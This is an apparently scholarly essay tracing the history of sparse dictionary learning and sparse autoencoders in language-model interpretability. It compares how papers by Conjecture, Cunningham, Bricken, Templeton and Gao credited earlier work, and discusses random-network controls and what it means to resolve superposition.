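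One feature in the largest dictionary was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Many other features responded to a single concept in several languages, and some responded to both examples and abstract discussions of a concept, such as code with a security flaw and prose about security flaws. Changing features' values altered the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their interpretations. To check how specific a feature was, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well the activating text matched the feature's description. They chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others for this analysis because their meanings were straightforward, and they do not present the four as typical.

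According to the abstract, the set of features was still incomplete, and there was still no rigorous method for deciding whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer near the end of the model. TopK fixes the number of active features, so they did not have to tune an L1 penalty and could more easily compare dictionaries of different sizes. Only 7% of the features were dead, leaving about 15 million in use. This was more than in the nominally larger dictionary for Claude, though the two teams may have counted dead features differently.

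Gao and colleagues also evaluated their autoencoders beyond the training loss, testing whether a dictionary contained features they had reason to expect, whether simple explanations could account for a feature's activations, and whether removing a feature affected only a few of the model's predictions. All these measures generally improved as the autoencoders grew.

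## How the sparse autoencoder papers credited earlier work

Readers who first encounter dictionary learning in a paper about Claude or GPT-4 will learn its history mainly from that paper's citations. Most of that history is covered in five publications: the interim report that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted for Conjecture in December 2022, the two papers of autumn 2023, and the two large-scale papers of 2024. The table lists whom each team credited, and for what.

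| Publication | Mathematics of dictionary learning | Sparse codes for embeddings | Yun and colleagues' BERT study | The 2022 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Olshausen and Field; Chen and colleagues; Donoho | nobody | not named | (same work) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Olshausen and Field; Lee and colleagues | nobody | "similar to" their own approach | "motivated this work" |
| Bricken and colleagues | readers referred to *Toy Models* | Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang, Panigrahi | dictionary learning, undercomplete | credited for focusing on sparse autoencoders |
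| Templeton and colleagues | Olshausen and Field; a textbook by Elad | Arora, Goh, Faruqui and two others | dictionary learning in two places, a sparse autoencoder in a third | absent from the related-work section |
| Gao and colleagues | Mallat and Zhang; Olshausen and Field | only Goh, cited for sparse autoencoders | a sparse autoencoder | listed as an application to language models |

All five teams treat the mathematics as borrowed. Where they go wrong, it is mostly in describing what an earlier paper did.

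### The mathematics

In the introduction to the Conjecture report, Sharkey and colleagues propose "sparse coding or sparse dictionary learning" for finding features in superposition. They cite Olshausen and Field's 1996 letter, Chen and colleagues' work on basis pursuit, and a 2003 paper by Donoho and others. Basis pursuit only finds codes for a fixed dictionary, so it is an odd choice for a project that had to learn one. K-SVD would have been a closer match, since its main test in 2006 was also to recover a known dictionary from artificial data.

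Cunningham and colleagues accurately cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper in their introduction and method section, and Lee and colleagues' fast solver in the method section. They seem to claim too much when they cite a textbook by Wright and Ma. The Conjecture report cites the book for a proof that L1 minimisation can recover linear combinations of the true features. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the claim that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the features themselves, and they use this to justify a sparse autoencoder. But L1 minimisation searches for each input's code separately, which a one-layer encoder does not do. O'Neill and colleagues later proved that such an encoder must get some codes wrong when the dictionary is overcomplete.

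Bricken and colleagues call their task "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning". They refer readers to the related-work section of *Toy Models of Superposition* for the history of sparse coding. The first version of that section cited no dictionary-learning algorithm.

The two 2024 papers give different starting points for this research. Templeton and colleagues trace this "classic line of machine learning research" back to Olshausen and Field. According to Gao and colleagues, Mallat and Zhang introduced sparse coding with an overcomplete dictionary in 1993, and Olshausen and Field "refined the idea" by learning the dictionary. Gao's order is more accurate, because sparse inference with designed dictionaries came first. But "refined" suggests that Olshausen and Field started from Mallat and Zhang's matching pursuit, when they presented their letter as continuing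 work on vision by Barlow and Field. "Machine learning" is also a loose label for a letter about the visual cortex, though Templeton and colleagues explain in a footnote that the method was originally used to model biological neurons.

### The autoencoder

The papers credit the autoencoder less carefully than the mathematics. In the Conjecture report, Sharkey and colleagues introduce it as one of the simplest and most scalable sparse coding algorithms, without citing a source. They were slightly surprised that it recovered the true features, and they mention other researchers working on the problem who had not expected this either.

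Of the five teams, only Gao and colleagues give a separate history of the sparse autoencoder. They start with a 2006 paper by Hinton and Salakhutdinov, which they credit with proposing the autoencoder, although researchers had been training autoencoders since the 1980s. They then cite Lee, Ekanadham and Ng's 2007 sparse network, Le and colleagues' face-detecting network, and work by Makhzani and Frey. They leave out Ranzato and colleagues' trained encoder of 2006 and the 2008 paper in which Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun described the sparse autoencoder as a limiting case of sparse coding. The omission is unfortunate because LeCun co-wrote both of these papers and the BERT study, so they connect the autoencoder to the earlier transformer research.

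Gao and colleagues are more exact on smaller points. They credit K-SVD and two other sources for the step of keeping the active atoms and refitting their weights. They also point out that one activation function, which sets every value below a positive threshold to zero, has been called TRec (2014), JumpReLU (2019) and ProLU (2024).

Bricken and colleagues cite Makhzani and Frey under disentanglement, a branch of machine learning that tries to give each independent factor in the data its own dimension. Bricken and colleagues distinguish disentanglement from their own problem because it typically looks for no more factors than there are dimensions. But Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder for handwritten digits had 1,000 hidden units for images of 784 pixels, so it belongs more naturally with overcomplete dictionary learning. Eight months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, Gao and colleagues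 used the autoencoder's TopK rule on GPT-4.

### Embeddings and BERT

Bricken and colleagues give the fullest credit to earlier work on embeddings. They place their paper in a "longer tradition" of decomposing neural activations and accurately describe five earlier studies in a sentence or two each. They note that Subramanian and colleagues had already used a sparse autoencoder. The fifth study, by Panigrahi and colleagues, used a different technique, latent Dirichlet allocation, which models each item as a mixture of topics.

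Templeton and colleagues go further, tracing "the modern notion of superposition" to the work of Arora and colleagues and of Goh. They write that many of the early papers "prefigured modern thinking" while often using different language. Arora and colleagues did use a similar term, however, writing that a word's senses lie in "linear superposition", in the older meaning of a weighted sum.

Cunningham and colleagues cite none of this work. They write that "a limited number of previous works" had learned dictionaries of sparsely active features in pretrained models, and name two, the BERT study and the Conjecture report. Even if word2vec doesn't count as a pretrained model of the relevant kind, Goh's networks and the BERT model Berend used do.

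Gao and colleagues cite Goh in their opening sentence, along with the 2023 and 2024 papers, as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find features in language models. But Goh used K-SVD, on networks for face photographs and image captions. Goh co-wrote Gao and colleagues' paper, so the mistake cannot be due to ignorance of the earlier work. More likely, "sparse autoencoder" had become the general name for any sparse dictionary learned from a network.

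Some teams also misdescribed the BERT study. Four of the five cite it, and two of those call it work on sparse autoencoders. Gao and colleagues do so in their related-work section. Templeton and colleagues first list it correctly among papers on dictionary learning, but a few paragraphs later they include its team among groups that had trained a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations. The second list also cites a paper by Tamkin and colleagues, which Templeton and colleagues elsewhere describe as a variant of dictionary learning with binary features. The error is still in the May 2026 version of the preprint.

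Saying that Yun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder in 2021 credits them with a method they did not use and hides the clearest technical difference between their work and that of Bricken and colleagues in 2023. Yun and colleagues found their codes with the iterative solver FISTA, whereas Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a trained encoder over iterative methods.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the BERT study best. They call it similar to their own approach but note that Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all the layers at once.

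Bricken and colleagues describe the BERT dictionary as undercomplete, which contradicts Yun and colleagues' own account of the method. Bricken's team thanks Olshausen, who co-wrote the BERT study, for detailed comments on their paper. His comments make the description a little more credible, but he may have seen a draft without that sentence, or may not have checked it.

### Credit between the teams of 2022 and 2023

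The three teams knew of each other's work. In the Conjecture report, Sharkey and colleagues thank Trenton Bricken for comments and test the idea, from an earlier paper of his, that autoencoders trained to remove noise learn sparse features. This worked on their artificial data, though slightly less well than the L1 penalty. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn of Anthropic for feedback, and Bricken and colleagues thank four of the five people who wrote Cunningham's paper, all except Sharkey.

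Their accounts of who inspired whom are also compatible. Bricken and colleagues say that *Toy Models* prompted Cunningham's investigation. Cunningham and colleagues say that they built on the Conjecture report, in which Sharkey and colleagues begin by citing Anthropic's results on superposition as the reason to look for a method.

Conjecture's influence on Anthropic is harder to judge. Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey's team "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", but that the Anthropic team was exploring it in parallel as one of several approaches. A comment under the Conjecture report supports their account of parallel work. Before Anthropic had published any results with sparse autoencoders, one of its researchers wrote, "We've been working on very similar things at Anthropic recently". Anthropic's team was already training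 autoencoders by gradient descent to find sparse codes, and had tried them on artificial data and on small networks that classify handwritten digits.

The same researcher listed what was new to Anthropic in the report: the use of dead units as a sign of the right dictionary size, the attention to flat regions in the training loss, the check for whether atoms reappear in larger dictionaries, and the method of setting the starting weights. So Conjecture was first to publish the approach and supplied several ways of checking the results, but Anthropic had probably developed the sparse autoencoder independently.

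Members of Cunningham's team described this history slightly differently. One said that both groups had followed the lead of the Conjecture report, but admitted not knowing how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Sharkey, who supervised Cunningham's project, later commented under the report that the two teams had used "the method identified in the post". Sharkey also estimated that the report had contributed "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress" to this line of research, which implies that someone else would otherwise have published the approach by the spring of 2023.

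In the same comment, Sharkey regretted having divided the L1 penalty by the number of atoms, which weakened the penalty for large dictionaries and made good settings harder to find. As Sharkey remembered it, Logan Smith had spotted the problem while working on Cunningham's paper. Bricken and colleagues also credit Smith for early features in a six-layer model, including one for dollar signs in mathematical typesetting. They report finding a German-language feature and title-case features like Smith's, and treat the match as evidence that such features recur across models.

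Two details in Bricken and colleagues' summary of the Conjecture work are doubtful. They say Sharkey's team studied a one-layer transformer, but the model in the December 2022 report had six layers. They may have meant the smaller model in the follow-up. They also say the team identified "a large (overcomplete) basis of features", but Sharkey and colleagues had called the evidence very weak and tentative. Sharkey later described the language-model results as "underwhelming" and regretted giving a figure for the number of features, because many people had read too much into it.

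In the comments, one reader described the earlier work as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Someone pointed out in reply that neither the timing nor the contents fitted that description, and the reader apologised. The corrected comment calls the report an early paper that Anthropic "then built on". This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own account, which describes the work as parallel.

### Where later papers place the origin

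Three publications from 2024 give a first idea of what happened to these credits. Two are papers on prominent training projects, one by Templeton and colleagues and the other by Gao and colleagues. The third, *Mechanistic?* by Saphra and Wiegreffe, is a critical history of the field. They were chosen for relevance, not at random, so they cannot show how common any pattern is in the much larger literature up to 2026.

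All three papers cite both Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues when they introduce sparse autoencoders as a way to study language models. None cites the Conjecture report there, and only Gao and colleagues mention it when discussing related work. Two of the three credit Olshausen and Field elsewhere, and the same two cite the BERT study.

The papers in this sample still cite the older mathematics, but the 2022 report has lost the most credit. Its format probably contributed, since it was a forum post labelled preliminary. Both 2023 papers then did the same thing more thoroughly, so a writer with room for two citations had little reason to add a third. By 2024 Cunningham was himself an author on the Anthropic paper, so the omission there is unlikely to reflect rivalry between the teams.

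Readers can also mistake a specific credit for a general one. Gao and colleagues say they take their baseline design from Bricken and colleagues, which is accurate, since Bricken and colleagues' paper specified that arrangement of biases and weights. A reader who sees only that sentence could easily conclude that Bricken and colleagues invented the sparse autoencoder, although their paper has a section explaining that they did not.

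### Complaints from neighbouring fields

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that two communities study the interpretability of language models with overlapping methods. The older one formed within natural language processing (NLP) and has had its own workshop since 2018. The other, which calls its work mechanistic interpretability, began in computer vision, where its methods were new. It moved to language models in 2021 without engaging the researchers who already studied them. Its members often came from outside the field because they were concerned about the risks of AI.

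Their explanation for the missing citations is mostly social. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some people in the AI safety community opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this work existed. Mechanistic researchers could also miss earlier NLP work, because popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer relying on such a guide might find the BERT study of March 2021 but would miss everything on word embeddings.

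Saphra and Wiegreffe also collected public complaints by NLP researchers. Yonatan Belinkov objected that a paper on controlling models through their internal representations ignored about five years of earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a classifier to read a property from a network's activations. Yoav Artzi's complaint was about word meaning and Tim Davidson's was about curved shapes in activation space, so none of the four complaints concerns dictionary learning.

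Anthropic's history of sparse dictionary learning is better than the one by its critics, Saphra and Wiegreffe, who cover the subject in a single clause. After citing Bricken and colleagues and 11 works that followed, they write that "sparse encoding is another longstanding interest" of NLP researchers, and they give seven references. These don't fully support the claim, because one is about sparse attention and another is about choosing a small set of neurons to modify, neither of which is dictionary learning. The list also omits papers by Arora and colleagues, Faruqui and colleagues, and Yun and colleagues, which would have supported the claim far better. Only two of the seven, Subramanian and Panigrahi, also appear in Bricken and colleagues' account of the "longer tradition".

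Saphra and Wiegreffe's broader argument is stronger because it concerns lessons as well as names. By 2019, probing researchers had found that many of their methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they had developed controls in response. Bricken and colleagues met a similar problem with their shuffled transformer in 2023, but they ran the control and reported it, so they had not overlooked the need for one. Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that recent calls to test sparse autoencoder features causally, by intervening on the model, repeat an earlier debate in the probing literature.

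Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, conceded in a 2023 panel discussion that the mechanistic community's academic publishing had not extended to specialised NLP venues. They also credit mechanistic researchers with making interpretability popular.

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made an earlier complaint that was closer to the subject of superposition. Casper published a series of posts on interpretability in 2023 and discussed them in an interview with Filan (2023). Casper thought the safety community's isolation from academic research was probably harmful, and reported being confused and held back by differences in terminology. Casper's main example was research on disentanglement, which Casper believed had produced useful methods for building interpretable networks when the safety community had produced none.

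Bricken and colleagues explain why they regard disentanglement as a different problem from dictionary learning, though they do not mention Casper's complaint. A disentangled network gives each factor its own dimension. A network that needs more features than it has dimensions can only be disentangled by discarding some of them, which hurts its performance. They cite two studies in which attempts to disentangle some features left others more entangled. Templeton and colleagues make the same distinction in 2024, and place dictionary learning closer to compressed sensing.

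Superposition is distinct from entanglement, not just a new name for it, but this does not make the older literature on entanglement irrelevant. The Conjecture report by Sharkey and colleagues cites a 2022 paper from that field by Whittington and colleagues, which had independently shown that autoencoders can recover the true features under certain constraints. These include sparse and non-negative activations, which Conjecture's own autoencoders also had.

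## Which novelty claims hold

The sparse autoencoder papers of 2023 claim little novelty for their method, but later papers sometimes credit them with more. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write that "pioneering work" by Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues "demonstrated this approach on small transformers". That describes the two teams' evidence better than their method. The table compares their work with its two most important predecessors.

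| | Arora and colleagues | Yun and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | one 300-dimensional vector per word | 40 million 768-dimensional vectors from several layers of BERT | 5 to 50 million vectors, mostly 512-dimensional, one layer at a time | 8 billion vectors from one layer of 512 neurons |
| Dictionary size | about 2,000 | unpublished | 1,024 in the main comparison | 512 to 131,072, mostly 4,096 |
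| Inference method | K-SVD, at most five atoms per word | FISTA with an L1 penalty | one-layer encoder | one-layer encoder |
| Tests of meaning | nearest words, repeated runs, police lineup | top examples, edited sentences, uses of "left" | automated scores against four alternatives | blinded ratings and automated scores against neurons |
| Tests of effect on the model | none | none | swapping and removing features | removing features and fixing them at high values |

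### Claims about the method

Nobody in this group claims to be the first to split learned vectors into sparse sums. Bricken and colleagues rightly call the decomposition "not new", as Faruqui and colleagues had done it for word2vec and GloVe in 2015. The survey by Klindt and colleagues starts in 1989 with Ritter and Kohonen, who grouped words with a self-organising map, a network that places similar inputs close together. Their method is less closely related, because such a map doesn't represent a word as a weighted sum.

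Berend had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer, BERT, in 2020, and Yun and colleagues followed in 2021. Calling the 2023 work "pioneering" is fairer if "this approach" means sparse autoencoders, but Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had trained those on a transformer by December 2022, with weak results. Subramanian and colleagues had used one on word vectors five years before that. The 2023 papers therefore deserve credit for the first convincing results from a sparse autoencoder on a transformer, but not for the idea of using one.

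In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) "introduce" a single autoencoder trained on the residual stream at every layer. Yun and colleagues had already fitted one dictionary to many of BERT's layers, for much the same reason, so only the use of an autoencoder is new.

Overcomplete dictionaries predate the work of Bricken and colleagues, who write, "Crucially, we decompose into more features than there are neurons," and describe the 2021 dictionary of Yun and colleagues as undercomplete. Even if they are right about that dictionary, Faruqui and colleagues had already used ten times as many atoms as dimensions for word vectors, and Berend's dictionary for BERT was also overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues added a careful comparison of dictionaries of very different sizes, all trained on the same transformer layer.

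### Claims about the evidence

Bricken and colleagues say their most important claim is that dictionary learning can extract features "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". Cunningham and colleagues similarly claim that their features are more interpretable than those from "alternative approaches". Researchers had long made similar comparisons for word vectors. According to Klindt and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues' sparse word vectors reached 92% precision on an interpretability test in 2012, compared with 46% for an ordinary matrix factorisation.

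For transformers, however, the claim holds, because Yun and colleagues had not rated their atoms against BERT's coordinates. Klindt and colleagues list both the 2021 study and the work of Bricken and colleagues under "qualitative interpretability", which understates the later work. Bricken and colleagues chose their detailed examples because they were easy to analyse, but their blinded ratings also covered ordinary features. They also checked that they had not merely rediscovered interpretable neurons. For instance, the neuron most similar to their feature for Hebrew text had a correlation of only 0.1 with it.

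The evidence that features affect a model's output is the most important advance. Cunningham and colleagues say they can find the features responsible for a behaviour "to a finer degree than previous decompositions". This claim is too broad, because they did not compare their dictionary with one learned by FISTA or K-SVD. Goh had edited vectors inside trained networks in 2016. But neither Yun and colleagues nor earlier word-embedding researchers had shown that changing an atom's weight changes a language model's predictions.

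Scale is the simplest novelty claim to check. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion vectors, 200 times the 40 million that Yun and colleagues used in 2021. If the 2021 vectors came equally from at least six layers, the difference for any one layer is more than a thousandfold. The autoencoders for Claude and GPT-4 later had millions of features, far more than any earlier dictionary for a language model.

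But the scale of Bricken and colleagues' work doesn't explain all the 2023 results. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about as many vectors as Yun and colleagues did in 2021. The dictionaries in Cunningham and colleagues' editing experiment needed only about 7 million vectors, less than a fifth of Yun and colleagues' total. The data and computing power for a causal test were therefore available in 2021.

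### Two readings of this history

A sceptic could say that the later researchers renamed and enlarged an old method. The equation dates from the 1990s, and the trained encoder from the 2000s. The name changed from "word factors" to "transformer factors" and then to "features". *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of satirical verses on a Stanford website, refers to SPINE, the autoencoder by Subramanian and colleagues, in the line "SPINE set the rules way back, but now it's cool".

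Even some of the discoveries may have precedents, in which case most of what changed between 2021 and 2024 was the budget. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the atom for repeated text in the BERT study may be related to induction heads, the parts of a transformer that recognise a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue. Other researchers described induction heads in 2022.

A defender of the later work's novelty would argue that the purpose changed. Yun and colleagues offer dictionary learning as a "visualization tool", and their experiments show which text activates an atom. The superposition hypothesis gave later researchers a reason to expect many more features than neurons, and to ask how a network uses them. For example, Cunningham and colleagues studied a feature that is active inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis, and traced which features in earlier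 layers activate it.

Bricken and colleagues also found features that interact through the text the model generates. One feature responds to words in capitals and another to underscores. Each raises the probability of tokens that activate the other, so the two can alternate as the model writes a variable name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Nobody could find this pattern from lists of top-activating examples alone, because it depends on what each feature makes the model predict.

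The sceptic is right about the algorithm, although later researchers did use it to answer a different question, as the defender says. But the defender gives superposition and scale too much credit. The capitals-and-underscores example comes from a dictionary of 512 features for 512 neurons, which is not overcomplete, and the editing experiment used less data than the BERT study. Superposition motivated these experiments, and scale later helped researchers find rarer features, but the main advance was to change the features and watch what the model did.

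### Features of the network or of the text

All this assumes that the features belong to the network. A dictionary could instead pick up regularities in the text that would survive in almost any network. Bricken and colleagues tested this possibility on a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. An earlier version had the bolder title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

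They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each, they compared the trained model with three random ones:

- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- a model with its weights redrawn in the same way, except for the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.

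As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random input vector each time a token occurred. The same token then had no consistent representation, so there should have been little for an autoencoder to find.

They trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many atoms as dimensions and 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation of each one. The same model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

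In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. For two of the models, Heap and colleagues also tried training on a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got similar results. The interpretability score was also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. On the one-billion-parameter model, an autoencoder with only four active features reconstructed the activations much less accurately but scored about as well.

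Heap and colleagues say that automated scores distinguished trained from random networks in the earlier one-layer experiment. That is true of the scores for output effects but not of the scores for activations.

### The replies

Some researchers compared the result to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, most commenters blame the scoring. One, apparently Leo Gao, predicts that features from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse" than those from real language models. Another considers the new paper a valid contribution because it covers many layers, but points out that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023.

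The most specific reply is that the random networks produce easily explained single-token features, as Anthropic's shuffled network did. The paper's examples support this, since features from the random networks respond to "trainers", "papers", "small" or "tasks" whatever the context. Some of the automatic explanations are also poor. For example, a feature that responds to the token "lat" got the description "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts".

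Heap and colleagues measured this difference by calculating how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations. Heap and colleagues do not deny that autoencoders find learned features, but they dispute that a high average score shows it.

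Some sparse structure survives a random network for a simple reason. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of atoms, and a layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, then

$$Wx=\sum_i a_i\,(Wd_i)$$

The atoms change direction, but the sparse code stays the same. A real layer does more than multiply by a matrix, so this is only part of the explanation. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a ReLU can make data look sparser than it was, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

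### What it means to resolve superposition

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that "it is possible to resolve superposition in language models" with their method. The random networks show why readable features are not enough to support this conclusion. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the smallest model has 512 dimensions. Before training, each token has its own random direction, and only one token is present at each input position, which fits the definition of superposition. An autoencoder could recover those directions correctly without finding anything the network had learned.

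To resolve superposition in the sense that matters for interpretability, a method would have to find most of the features that the network learned and uses. Tests on the output help show whether the features it finds were learned and are used. A random network makes useless predictions, so removing a feature from it can't disrupt a learned skill. Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed learned behaviour when they swapped features, but only on one task.

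Comparisons between separately trained models can also include the features' effects. Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic feature and its counterpart in a second model had closely matching activations, but their effects on possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Much of the disagreement came from small effects on irrelevant tokens. When they considered only the token that actually came next, features that matched in activation usually matched in effect too, which is better evidence than matching activations alone.

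Korznikov and colleagues' results also cast doubt on some causal tests. They kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. One version had fixed random atoms, another had fixed random encoder weights, and in a third every atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a benchmark of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

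These baselines are only partly random. In the first two versions, the other half of the autoencoder can still learn. In the third, an atom can turn by up to 37 degrees. An atom that starts perpendicular to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, which is very high in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. The results show that these benchmarks can't distinguish good atoms from mediocre ones, but not that the atoms are meaningless.

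They also tested artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, far more features per dimension than in Sharkey and colleagues' experiment. When some features were much more common than others, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. The test was severe because about 20 features were active at a time, and by the usual rule from compressed sensing, recovering their weights takes roughly 100 dimensions multiplied by some constant. Still, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so it was possible to find the atoms. Cunningham and colleagues had cited Sharkey and colleagues' easier experiment as evidence that the method recovers true features.

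The best recent evidence on the other side comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which studied two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 atoms had a match in all five larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 atoms. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Many features are therefore not accidents of dictionary size or of one dataset. But a feature for the word "tasks" would probably also recur in a random network, so recurrence doesn't show that a model learned the feature.

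Researchers have not established that they have resolved superposition for any language model as a whole. They have good evidence that models use certain individual features, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

### The same problem in 2021

The random-network result applies at least as strongly to the BERT study, because Yun and colleagues relied almost entirely on the text that activates each atom. Most of their low-level atoms correspond to a single word, a kind of feature that random transformers produce easily. Their test on "left" is somewhat stronger evidence, since it shows the atom starting to separate two uses of the word in the early layers. But a random transformer also mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, and "had left" and "the left" have different neighbours. Without a random-network control, nobody knows how much of the 96.5% score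 depends on what BERT had learned.

The atoms for unit conversions and biographies are more likely to reflect training. They respond to combinations of many different words, and some of these patterns appear only in later layers, whereas features in the random Pythia models stayed simple at every depth. This argument is by analogy, because the Pythia results come from a different model and a different algorithm. Learning a second dictionary from a BERT with random weights would have tested the claim directly and taken only about two more days on the same graphics card.
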